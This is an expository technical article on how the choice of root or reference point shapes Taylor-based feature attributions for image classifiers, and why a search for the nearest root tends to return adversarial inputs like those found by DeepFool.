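# Choosing the root point in Taylor-based explanations, and how the search can end at an adversarial input

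## What a Taylor-based explanation is

A Taylor-based explanation is a kind of feature attribution, the branch of explainable AI that divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model into contributions from the input's features. The user picks a second input to compare with the original and expands the model around that second input as a Taylor series, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a polynomial. The terms of the polynomial serve as the contributions. Most research concerns image classifiers, whose features are pixels and whose contributions form a picture.

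A Taylor-based explanation treats a trained classifier as a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one per pixel, and returns a single number, the score for a class such as "building". The image network VGG-16, for example, takes 224 × 224 images, which have 50,176 pixels (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses a positive score to mean that the object is present, a negative score to mean that it is absent, and zero to mark the greatest uncertainty. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015), the score is never negative, and zero means that the image contains no such object. Under both conventions, the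 goal is to take an image with a positive score and find which pixels the score came from.

In a linear model, it is easy to see how much each feature contributes to the score. If $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (1, 2), the score is 5, of which 3 comes from the first feature and 2 from the second. A deep network's score isn't usually written as a sum like this, so Taylor-based explanations use a Taylor expansion to get one.

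### The expansion and its terms

The gradient of $f$ at a point, written $\nabla f$, is a list of slopes, one per feature: how fast the score rises as that feature alone increases. The Hessian, $H$, is a table with one row and one column per feature, and its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ increases. Around a point $\tilde{x}$, the Taylor expansion to second order is

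$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(\tilde{x})^\top (x - \tilde{x}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - \tilde{x})^\top H(\tilde{x})\,(x - \tilde{x}) + \dots$$

where the dots stand for terms of third and higher order. Now choose $\tilde{x}$ so that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$. The constant drops out, and the gradient term is a sum with one summand per feature:

$$R_i = [\nabla f(\tilde{x})]_i \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

The number $R_i$ is the relevance of feature $i$, and a heatmap shows the relevances of all pixels as an image. Samek and colleagues point out that a feature gets a large relevance only if its value differs from its value at $\tilde{x}$ and the score is sensitive to it there. They apply the formula to a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its recipe. In the explanation of one low prediction, the low cement content and young age of the concrete are reasons for the low value, and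 a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offsets them.

The second-order terms, $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ij}(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)(x_j - \tilde{x}_j)$, belong to pairs of features. Montavon and colleagues leave them out because it is hard to say how two pixels should share a joint term. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) gave up on expansions beyond first order because of the number of mixed derivatives. For 50,176 pixels, the Hessian has about 2.5 billion entries.

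*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, illustrates the calculation with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. The gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$. At (1, 0), where the function is zero, the gradient is (0, 1) and the difference from the input is also (0, 1), so expanding around this point gives relevances of 0 and 1. Expanding around (0, 1) gives 1 and 0. The two points are equally close to the input, and for such ties Bach and colleagues suggest averaging, which gives each feature one half. The function is also zero at (0, 0), but so is its gradient, so both relevances are zero and the second-order term accounts for the entire output.

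### What a good root point does

The formula works around any point where the score is zero, so the reason for preferring one has to come from elsewhere. Montavon and colleagues illustrate what they want with a cartoon. A hypothetical classifier detects buildings. The input is a photograph of a building with trees and sky around it, and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Subtract the second from the first and the surroundings cancel, which leaves an image of the building alone. The gradient at the blurred photograph measures how strongly the "building" score reacts to each pixel. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel gives a heatmap that is blank over the trees and sky and picks out the parts of the building that matter most. (With a colour photograph this yields one heatmap per colour channel, and they add these together.)

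The blurred photograph works because it differs from the original in the one respect that the question is about. But the classifier is imaginary, and the root point in the cartoon did not come out of a search: somebody who knew what a building looks like chose what to blur. To get from the cartoon to a procedure, Montavon and colleagues describe a good root point as one that removes the object while deviating as little as possible from the input, and they offer the nearest root as an example:

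$$\min_{\xi} \; \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0$$

where $\xi$ ranges over the permitted inputs. Bach and colleagues want a close point for the sake of precision, since a Taylor expansion generally gets worse with distance. These are sensible demands, but something has gone missing on the way. The formula asks for a zero score and a small distance in pixel values. It does not ask for the building to be gone.

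### Roots, references and the residual

A *root point* is a point where the explained function is zero and around which the user expands it. A *reference point* is any point against which the user explains an input, whether or not the function is zero there; much of the literature calls it a baseline. Sarpong and Commey list an all-zero input, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, and a blurred copy of the image as the common choices. Cui and Fan fed an all-black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them, and DETR still returned boxes and class scores. The black image is therefore usable as a reference point for DETR but is not a root point, so the relevances can account only for the difference between the outputs for the input and the black image, $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$.

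Any such explanation is relative to its reference point. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) demonstrates this on Lorenz-63, a three-variable toy model of convection. With the network and attribution method fixed, moving the reference point from the long-run average to a state at the edge of the system's range changed the explanations considerably. According to the paper, a variable can look important simply because its value is far from the reference.

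Two properties help to judge a heatmap. *Conservation* means that the pixel relevances add up to the model's score, and *positivity* means that none of them is negative. For a smooth function, the nearest root guarantees positivity because the gradient at the root and the line from the root to the input are both perpendicular to the surface $f = 0$, so the two factors in each $R_i$ never have opposite signs. (If the score is smooth and never falls below zero, every root is a minimum with a gradient of zero, so the first-order heatmap is zero everywhere and satisfies positivity only trivially.) A heatmap can have both properties and still be useless. Montavon and colleagues give two examples, one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and one that puts all of it on the first pixel. Any meaning a heatmap has must come from the method that produced it, which for a Taylor expansion includes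 the root point.

The *residual* is the part of the output that the retained terms do not account for. In a first-order expansion, it contains the second-order (Hessian) term and all higher-order terms. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) calls the explanation partial because these terms are rarely zero. The residual can be large, as it was when Montavon and colleagues (2015) trained a small network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit. They used as the root point the nearest image that brought the score below a tenth of its original value. The heatmaps were mostly positive and fell mainly on the correct digit, but they did not account for a large fraction of the output.

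The size of the residual depends on the shape of the function between the two points. Many image classifiers are *ReLU networks*, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. The resulting function is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. We use *linear region* to mean a connected set of inputs on which the network has one constant gradient. (*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) finds six non-equivalent definitions in use.) For example, a single neuron that computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has gradient (1, 1) where $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 1 and (0, 0) where it is less than 1. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the nearest root is (½, ½), on the border between the two regions. If we expand around that root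 using the gradient from the input's side of the border, the relevances are ½ and ½ and the residual is zero, because the function is linear within a region. If we instead expand around the root (0, 0), in the other region, the gradient is zero and the whole output is residual.

### Adversarial inputs and the data manifold

An *adversarial input* is an input changed so slightly that a person sees no meaningful difference, while the model's output changes greatly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first documented the effect systematically, and according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) they also found that the same altered images can cause errors in networks with other architectures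 and training data, so the effect is not limited to a few badly built models. An *adversarial root point* is a root point that is also an adversarial input. In the panda example, this would be a picture that still shows a panda even though the score has dropped to zero.

Where real data lie also matters. A 224 × 224 grid filled with random values looks like static, and practically never like a photograph. Researchers assume that real data lie near a lower-dimensional surface, called the *data manifold*. The *tangent space* at an input consists of the directions in which the input can change slightly while staying near that surface. For a photograph, these directions plausibly include brightening the whole image a little, but not adding faint static.

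For example, suppose that in the data for the earlier product function, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, a case that Sarpong and Commey also consider. The manifold is then the diagonal line, and the tangent space at (1, 1) is the direction along that line. The root points that conserve the output, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are off the manifold, so they never occur as inputs. The only root on the line is (0, 0), where the first-order relevances are zero.

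### Where the idea came from

The method comes from econometrics. In 1973 the economist Ronald Oaxaca split the gap in average log earnings between two groups into a part due to their different characteristics and a part due to the different returns on those characteristics. In the notation of Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, the first part is a list of coefficients multiplied by the differences between the group averages, much like the relevance formula. The sizes of the parts depend on which group serves as the reference. Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, had already derived Oaxaca's formula from a first-order Taylor expansion and extended it to nonlinear models, where it leaves a remainder. Bach and colleagues were among those who applied the idea to image classifiers, as one way to do what they called pixel-wise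 decomposition. They left the expansion point as a free parameter, which should be a root close to the input.

### The central problem

For large networks, those two conditions are not enough. In 2017 Montavon, Lapuschkin (formerly Sebastian Bach) and colleagues published the journal version of the 2015 paper under the same title. Its section on Taylor decomposition replaces the blurred building with a warning that in large deep networks the nearest root is often imperceptibly different from the input. The difference between them is then a faint pattern that a viewer can hardly interpret, and this pattern replaces the building in the relevance formula. Montavon and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for expanding each neuron separately.

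Samek and colleagues list the choice of root point among the basic difficulties of explaining deep networks, because the root point must be close to the data but must not be an adversarial input. They attribute the difficulty partly to the large number of pixels, whose small individual effects can add up to a large change in the score. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) cautions that a search through the training images may have the opposite problem, returning roots too distant for the Taylor approximation to be accurate. A usable root point has to be near enough for the expansion to hold, but it must also differ from the input in something that a person would recognise as the reason for the score.

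## How the expansion point changes a gradient explanation

In a first-order expansion, the expansion point $\tilde{x}$ sets the zero-order term $f(\tilde{x})$, the slopes $\nabla f(\tilde{x})$, and the differences $x - \tilde{x}$ that the slopes multiply. The choice of $\tilde{x}$ has to meet a separate requirement for each.

The zero-order term belongs to no feature, so the heatmap leaves out any part of the output that this term contains. A root is useful because the term is zero there. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* adds that if a sigmoid function converts the network's scores into probabilities, a score of zero means a probability of 50%. The relevances then describe how each feature moved the network away from a 50% prediction.

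The gradient at $\tilde{x}$ has to stand in for the slopes everywhere between $\tilde{x}$ and $x$. In a ReLU network this works if the two points share a linear region. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, make this a requirement, because the gradient in another region may be quite different and nothing then limits the size of the residual. (A root outside the region can still happen to leave no residual, if the function bends away from a straight line and later returns to it, but nobody can count on that.)

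The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ has to isolate the evidence, as it did in the blurred-building cartoon.

It is hard to find a root that both leaves a small residual and differs from the input in an informative way. Sixt and Landgraf point out that linear regions are tiny, and that in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the depth of the network. A point in the same region as a photograph is therefore nearly the same photograph. Blurring a building in the photograph changes thousands of pixels by a lot, so it is likely to cross many region borders, which tends to leave a large residual. Sometimes the input's region contains no root at all.

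### A function with two kinks

A function of one feature is enough to show this. Take two ReLU neurons and add their outputs:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x-1) + \max(0,\, x-3)$$

At $x = 5$ the first neuron contributes 4 and the second contributes 2, so the output is 6. The slope is 0 below 1, then 1 up to 3, and 2 from there on. Every root lies at 1 or below. Here is what a first-order expansion gives at several points, using the right-hand slope at the kinks:

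| Expansion point | Zero-order term | Slope | First-order term | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4.9 | 5.8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Expanding at the root 0 explains none of the output, because the function is flat there. Expanding at the root 1 explains 4 and leaves a residual of 2, which is the second neuron's entire contribution. That neuron is inactive at 1, so its slope there is zero. The residual disappears only if the expansion point is at 3 or above, where both neurons are active. But the function is at least 2 in that region, so it has no root there, and the missing 2 moves from the residual to the zero-order term.

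Samek and colleagues describe the same difficulty in deep networks. Some neurons respond to only a few inputs and others to many more, so a prediction is a sum of local and global effects. It may then be impossible to find a root from which a linear expansion gives the prediction. In the example, $\max(0, x-1)$ is the more global effect and $\max(0, x-3)$ the more local one. Removing the global effect requires lowering $x$ to 1, but the local effect is already zero at $x = 3$.

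This problem arises when neurons with different thresholds depend on the same feature. We should expect that to be the normal case in an image network, where a great many neurons depend on the same pixels. If the neurons depend on different features instead, as in $\max(0, x_1-1) + \max(0, x_2-3)$ at the input (5, 5), the root (1, 3) lies on the border of the input's region and gives relevances of 4 and 2 with no residual.

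### Sensitivity analysis: a point next to the input

Many explanations skip the search for a root and use the gradient at the input itself. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by its squared slope, $(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$. Montavon and colleagues show that this is also a Taylor expansion, around a point one tiny step downhill from the input:

$$\xi = x - \delta\, \nabla f(x)$$

where $\delta$ is a very small number. The difference $x - \xi$ is then $\delta\,\nabla f(x)$, and multiplying it by the gradient gives each pixel $\delta\,(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$. If the step stays within the linear region, there is no residual.

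The drawback is that the zero-order term is left unexplained. In the two-kink example with $\delta = 0.01$, that term is 5.96, the output at the expansion point 4.98, and the feature receives only 0.04. Halving $\delta$ roughly halves the relevance, so the absolute relevance values are meaningless and only the ratios between pixels can be useful.

Even the ratios don't show what the user wanted to know. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues explain that sensitivity analysis of a car detector shows what would make the image more or less a car, not what makes it a car. Bach and colleagues also object to the method because the slope at a point has no direct relation to the value there, and the gradient does not have to point towards a nearby root. It can point to a local optimum where the score still has the same sign.

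In the experiment on real images, which showed a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit, sensitivity analysis put most of the relevance on the correct digit. But the relevance was uneven, with a few pixels reacting strongly, and a considerable amount fell on the border of the image, which contains no information.

### Gradient × Input: a point near the origin

Gradient × Input also uses the gradient at the input, but multiplies it by the feature's value:

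$$R_i = x_i \cdot [\nabla f(x)]_i$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input looks like the relevance formula with an all-zero image as the root, except that the gradient is taken at the input instead of at the root. This difference doesn't matter for ReLU networks without biases, for the reason given in the 2017 tutorial.

Multiply the input by a positive number $t$. Without biases, every weighted sum in the first layer is multiplied by $t$ too. None of the sums changes sign, so the same neurons stay on and their outputs also grow by the factor $t$. The same thing happens in the next layer and so on to the output, which means that

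$$f(tx) = t\,f(x) \quad \text{for } t \ge 0.$$

Since no neuron switches on or off along the way, the gradient is the same at every point on the ray from just above the origin to $x$. Now expand around $\varepsilon x$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. The zero-order term is $\varepsilon f(x)$, which shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$. The gradient equals $\nabla f(x)$. The difference is $(1-\varepsilon)x$, which approaches $x$. There is no residual, because the expansion point and the input share a linear region, so the relevances $x_i[\nabla f(x)]_i$ add up to the output exactly. (The expansion has to be near the origin and not at it, because the origin is where the kinks meet and the gradient there is undefined.)

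In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) built networks to fit this result by removing the bias from every layer. They found the loss of accuracy in two application domains surprisingly minor. They also proved that in such networks, Gradient × Input, which needs one gradient evaluation, equals Integrated Gradients from an all-zero reference point. Integrated Gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages gradients along a path and usually needs 20 to 300 of them.

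Without biases, the zero image is always a suitable root, so no search is needed. The difference between the input and this root is the entire image, including the trees and sky as well as the building, so only the gradient can keep the trees and sky out of the heatmap. Any pixel whose value is zero gets no relevance, even if it belongs to the building.

### What biases change

Most networks do have biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, extend the result to them by treating the biases as additional inputs. The output of a ReLU network with biases $b$ is then

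$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x + \nabla_b f(x)^\top b$$

where $\nabla_b f$ contains the slope of the output with respect to each bias. In the two-kink example the biases are −1 and −3, both neurons are on, and the sum is $2 \cdot 5 - 1 - 3 = 6$. Gradient × Input reports only the first part, which is 10, for an output of 6.

Expanding around the origin explains 0, as the table showed. Gradient × Input gives 10 because it takes the slope at 5 and extends it to 0, past both kinks, but the actual fall between the two points is 6. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) classifies Gradient × Input as a first-order expansion around the input, evaluated at zero.

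A gradient explanation can also err in the opposite direction. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function $1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which rises to 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 but the slope is 0, so Gradient × Input assigns zero relevance to the only feature. Researchers call this saturation.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no heatmap can, in general, both account for the output and stay the same throughout a linear region. Within such a region, a network with $D$ features is described by $D$ slopes and one constant, but a heatmap has room for only $D$ numbers. Their solution assigns relevance to the biases of the neurons as well as to the pixels. The biases matter in practice because many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and acts as a further set of biases, often much larger than the explicit ones. However, Srinivas and Fleuret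 have to approximate to display the result as a single heatmap. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that the version for images discards the bias terms of the fully connected layers, so it does not add up exactly to the network's output.

### Shattered gradients

In deep networks, the gradient can change drastically between neighbouring points. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled Brownian motion, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

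For a typical pair of inputs, the correlation between the two gradients halves with every layer. Half the neurons in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, so a neuron that is on for the first input is on for the second only half the time. After 24 layers the correlation is about one in 17 million. It falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers; with batch normalisation, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the depth.

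These results are for untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, but training does not seem to remove it. Samek and colleagues gave a trained VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and recorded the score for "barbell". The gradient changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did.

When an explanation depends on the gradient at a single point, moving $\tilde{x}$ slightly can produce a different heatmap even if the zero-order term and the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ barely change. This can happen even when the expansion is exact. The 2017 tutorial uses the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a small ReLU network without biases can compute. Gradient × Input attributes the whole output to the first feature at (1.01, 1) and to the second at (1, 1.01). Both explanations satisfy conservation, although the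 inputs are nearly identical. Montavon and colleagues saw similar jumps in a trained digit classifier when they slid a handwritten "2" across the image. The score varied little, but the share of relevance in each quarter of the image changed a lot.

### Changing the coding of the input

Gradient × Input uses zero as the reference value for every pixel, but the colour zero represents depends on how the image is coded. It is black in one file format and may be white or mid-grey in another. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested what happens to explanations when only the coding changes in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*.

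They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. To do this, they changed only the biases of the first layer. If the shift adds $m$ to every input, the new bias of a neuron with weights $w$ is

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

which cancels the shift before it reaches the rest of the network. The two networks have the same weights, the same gradients and the same output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

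The plain gradient necessarily gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, but Gradient × Input gave different ones. In the usual coding, the strokes are near 1 and the background is 0, so only the strokes can receive relevance. After the shift, the strokes are near 0 and the background is −1, so the background can receive relevance too. Integrated Gradients also changed when its reference point was the all-zero image, but not when the reference was black, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the smallest pixel value in the data.

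The two-kink function behaves the same way. If we subtract 2 from the feature, so that the input becomes 3, and adjust the biases to match, the output is still 6 and the slope is still 2, but Gradient × Input falls from 10 to 6. It now equals the output, so conservation holds exactly, but only because we happened to shift the feature by 2.

An explanation relative to black should differ from an explanation relative to white, so the difference between the two heatmaps is defensible, but only if the user knows what the reference point depicts and has a reason for choosing it. Zero is often just a default. In the formula, shifting the reference point together with the data leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the heatmap also stays the same. The unstable explanations came from references that stayed at a fixed number while the meaning of that number changed.

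A black reference is not reliable either. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the heatmaps of Integrated Gradients for both the black and the zero reference. Finally, they picked one digit and calculated the shift that would make Gradient × Input return a drawing of a cat, limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible. The classifier's predictions did not change, but the heatmaps showed a cat. Of the attribution methods tested, only PatternAttribution, which estimates its root points from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

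Normalising the data beforehand would have undone these shifts, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it would not undo some other transformations. They also note that anybody would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but could easily miss a similar distortion in an audio or language model.

### Criteria for a good attribution

Deng and colleagues tried to turn such observations into general criteria. They rewrote seven attribution methods as Taylor expansions around the input, evaluated at a reference point, and proposed three principles. The expansion should have a low approximation error. The method should assign each term only to the features that occur in it, dividing interaction terms among the features involved. The reference point should be unbiased, meaning that it is about equally far from the input in every feature.

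The last principle addresses a problem with black reference images. With pixel values up to 255, a white pixel differs from black by 255 and a black pixel by 0, so the method highlights white areas even if the object is black. In one example, the explanation of a corgi photograph favoured the white areas for this reason.

By their count, Gradient × Input satisfies none of the principles, Integrated Gradients satisfies the first two, and Expected Gradients, which averages over many reference points, satisfies all three. They then compared six methods on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Methods that satisfied more principles tended to better predict the effect of removing parts of the image, and to place more of their highest-scoring pixels inside the box people had drawn around the object. This evidence is suggestive, but six methods are few, and the top two also average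 many gradients. Because of gradient shattering, the averaging alone might explain much of their lead.

The principle of an unbiased reference is harder to accept. It would rule out the blurred building, whose distance from the photograph is deliberately uneven. Deng and colleagues observe that the simplest unbiased reference, the input plus a constant, usually doesn't change the output, which leaves nothing to explain. They suggest averaging over references that consist of the input plus a little random noise. But if the noise hardly changes the score, nearly all of the output stays in the zero-order term, which is the same weakness that sensitivity analysis has. If a faint change of similar size at every pixel does lower the score to zero, the reference meets the principle and is a root, but it still shows the same building.

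## Why a search for the nearest root finds adversarial inputs

Suppose that a search changes an image by $r$ and so ends at $x + r$. The nearest-root problem of Montavon and colleagues is then

$$\min_r \; \|r\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = 0$$

with the added condition that every pixel stays within its permitted range. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted the smallest change that makes a classifier switch labels:

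$$\min_r \; \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) \neq \hat{k}(x)$$

where $\hat{k}$ is the label. They call the solution an adversarial perturbation. Squaring the length makes no difference to which change is shortest. If there are only two classes and the label depends on the sign of $f$, the label switches where $f$ crosses zero. The two problems then have the same solution, except that the attack has to go a hair further to reach the other side.

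DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on this definition, is a root search. It replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to the nearest point where the approximation is zero, and repeats this until the label switches. They compare the two-class version to Newton's method for finding roots. In practice the search often converges to a point on the surface $f = 0$, where the label has not yet switched, so they lengthen the total change by 2% to cross it. Without this extension, the attack would often return a root point that could be used for a Taylor expansion.

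When there are more than two classes, the nearest root can be further away than the nearest change of label. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 8 for "building" and 3 for "tree". The label switches once "tree" overtakes "building", perhaps at 5 each, whereas a root requires the "building" score to fall to zero. This difference disappears if the user explains the margin between the two classes instead of a single score, because the roots of the margin are the points where the classes tie. The range condition also makes little difference, because it excludes pixels darker than black or brighter than white but permits any faint static that stays within the range.

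Neither formula has a term for what a person would notice. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) makes the same point about counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for the model's decision to change. The formal task is again to find the closest input that the network assigns to another class. The paper calls it an apparent paradox that researchers treat the result as an explanation in one field and an attack in the other.

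### The linear case

For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, we can write the nearest root down directly. The roots form a flat surface perpendicular to $w$, so the shortest way there runs along $w$. A step of $-t\,w$ lowers the score by $t\,\|w\|^2$, and the score has to fall by $f(x)$, so $t = f(x)/\|w\|^2$ and

$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

This is also the formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give for the smallest adversarial perturbation of a linear classifier. Multiplying the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ by the gradient, which is $w$ everywhere, gives the relevances:

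$$R_i = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

The relevances add up to $f(x)$, and for a positive score none of them is negative. (Montavon and colleagues also apply this formula to single neurons, under the name $w^2$-rule.)

The share of pixel $i$ is $w_i^2/\|w\|^2$, which does not depend on the image. The image affects only $f(x)$, which scales the whole heatmap. Two photographs with the same score therefore get the same heatmap, even if the building is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Gradient × Input would give $x_i w_i$, which does depend on the pixel's value.

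Something similar holds for smooth nonlinear functions. If the gradient at the nearest root is not zero and no pixel has hit the end of its range, the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ is parallel to that gradient. Each pixel's difference is then the same multiple of its slope, so its relevance is proportional to the squared slope at the root. The result is a rescaled sensitivity analysis, taken at the root instead of at the input. Each pixel's share of the relevance also equals its share of the squared distance between the input and the root, so the heatmap is proportional to the adversarial perturbation squared pixel by pixel.

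### An example with two features

Take the function $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ and suppose that in the data only $x_1$ ever varies, while $x_2$ is always zero. The input is (1, 0), with a score of 1. Since $\|w\|^2 = 1 + 9 = 10$, the nearest root is

$$(1, 0) - \tfrac{1}{10}(1, 3) = (0.9,\, -0.3)$$

and the relevances are 0.1 for the first feature and 0.9 for the second. The point (0, 0) is also a root. Expanding there gives relevances of 1 and 0.

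| Root point | Distance from the input | Occurs in the data | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.3) | 0.32 | no | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 |

The nearest root assigns 90% of the score to a feature that has the same value in every input the model will ever receive, although only $x_1$ distinguishes this input from others. Both explanations are conservative and positive, and neither leaves a residual because the function is linear, so the formal tests cannot be used to choose between them. Choosing the nearer root selects the wrong explanation.

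Unless the training procedure penalises large weights, it does nothing to stop a model from having a large weight on a feature that never varies. If $x_2$ is zero in every training example, a weight of 3, 0 or 30 gives the same predictions and the same training error, so the weight stays at its initial value. With a weight of 30, the nearest root would be only 0.03 away, and the second feature would receive 99.9% of the relevance. So the more strongly the model reacts to changes that never occur in the data, the closer the nearest root is and the less relevance the heatmap gives to features that do vary.

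The range condition would fix this example, because (0, 0) would be the only root if features could not be negative. But if $x_2$ is constant at 0.5 instead of 0 and we adjust the bias to match, the nearest root is (0.9, 0.2), well inside a range from 0 to 1, and the relevances are again 0.1 and 0.9. Most pixels in a photograph are in the middle of their range, so their values can usually change a little in either direction.

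The nearest root's heatmap is correct about the function, because lowering the score takes a smaller change in $x_2$ than in $x_1$. But a user who asks why this input scored 1 probably wants to know about the input. The data-based root points of PatternAttribution would give the relevances (1, 0).

### Many small changes

With two features, a person would notice the change from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.3). An image has far more features, and this makes the change at each of them much smaller. Take a linear score on 50,176 pixels, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01, and an image with a score of 10. Then $\|w\|^2$ is about 5.02, and the formula for the nearest root changes each pixel by

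$$\frac{10}{5.02} \times 0.01 \approx 0.02$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this change is about five steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changing each pixel lowers the score by only 0.0002, but across all 50,176 pixels the score drops by about 10. To get the same drop from one pixel, we would have to change it by 1,000.

If the building covers a quarter of the image and blurring changes each of its pixels by 0.2, the blurred photograph is at a distance of about 22 from the original, while the nearest root is at about 4.5. A search for the nearest root will therefore not return the blurred photograph, even if it is a root.

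If we change each pixel by 0.02 in a random direction instead of following the signs of the weights, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.04. This is why ordinary camera noise does not erase the building from the classifier's output. A search can find equally faint noise that does, because it uses the gradient to choose which way to move each pixel.

In this example every pixel gets the same relevance, about 0.0002, so the heatmap is a uniform grey. In a trained network the slopes differ in size from pixel to pixel, which makes the heatmap speckled. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes adversarial perturbations as unstructured, high-frequency noise without recognisable patterns. A nearest-root heatmap is the square of such a perturbation, so it also looks like noise and does not show a building.

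Experiments on real networks can check this calculation. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of image size by training networks on the same pictures at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The pictures came from three collections of vegetable seeds, food photographs, and AI-generated images that the network had to match to their generator. For each collection and image size, they trained four network designs under four training regimes, three of which included a defence against attacks, for a total of 192 networks. They attacked each network with small gradient steps, tuned to find the smallest change that caused a mistake.

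Larger images needed smaller changes per pixel. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of them fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for the generated images. For an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the typical change on food photographs fell from about one step on the 0 to 255 scale to about a third of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

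The linear calculation predicts the direction of this trend correctly, but not its size. If the weights shrink as the image grows, so that the score stays in the same range, the mean squared change should fall by the same factor as the number of pixels rises, which here is 39. For the undefended ResNet-50, it fell about 8-fold on food and about 130-fold on generated images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger where classification relies on weak cues, as in telling image generators apart.

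### Warnings about adversarial reference points

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend checking that the reference point has a score near zero, but warn that this is not enough. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can give it a zero score for "elephant". The altered picture passes the check, but the resulting heatmap can contain artifacts that come from the reference rather than the input. They therefore also want the reference point to contain no signal, and suggest a black image.

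A nearest root has a different defect. It adds no microscope to the image, but it still shows the elephant because it looks like a copy of the input. Samek and colleagues show a reference point with no meaningful visual difference from the original image, although the network's output has changed dramatically. They attribute this to the number of pixels and to noise in the gradient, which makes the model overreact to certain small changes.

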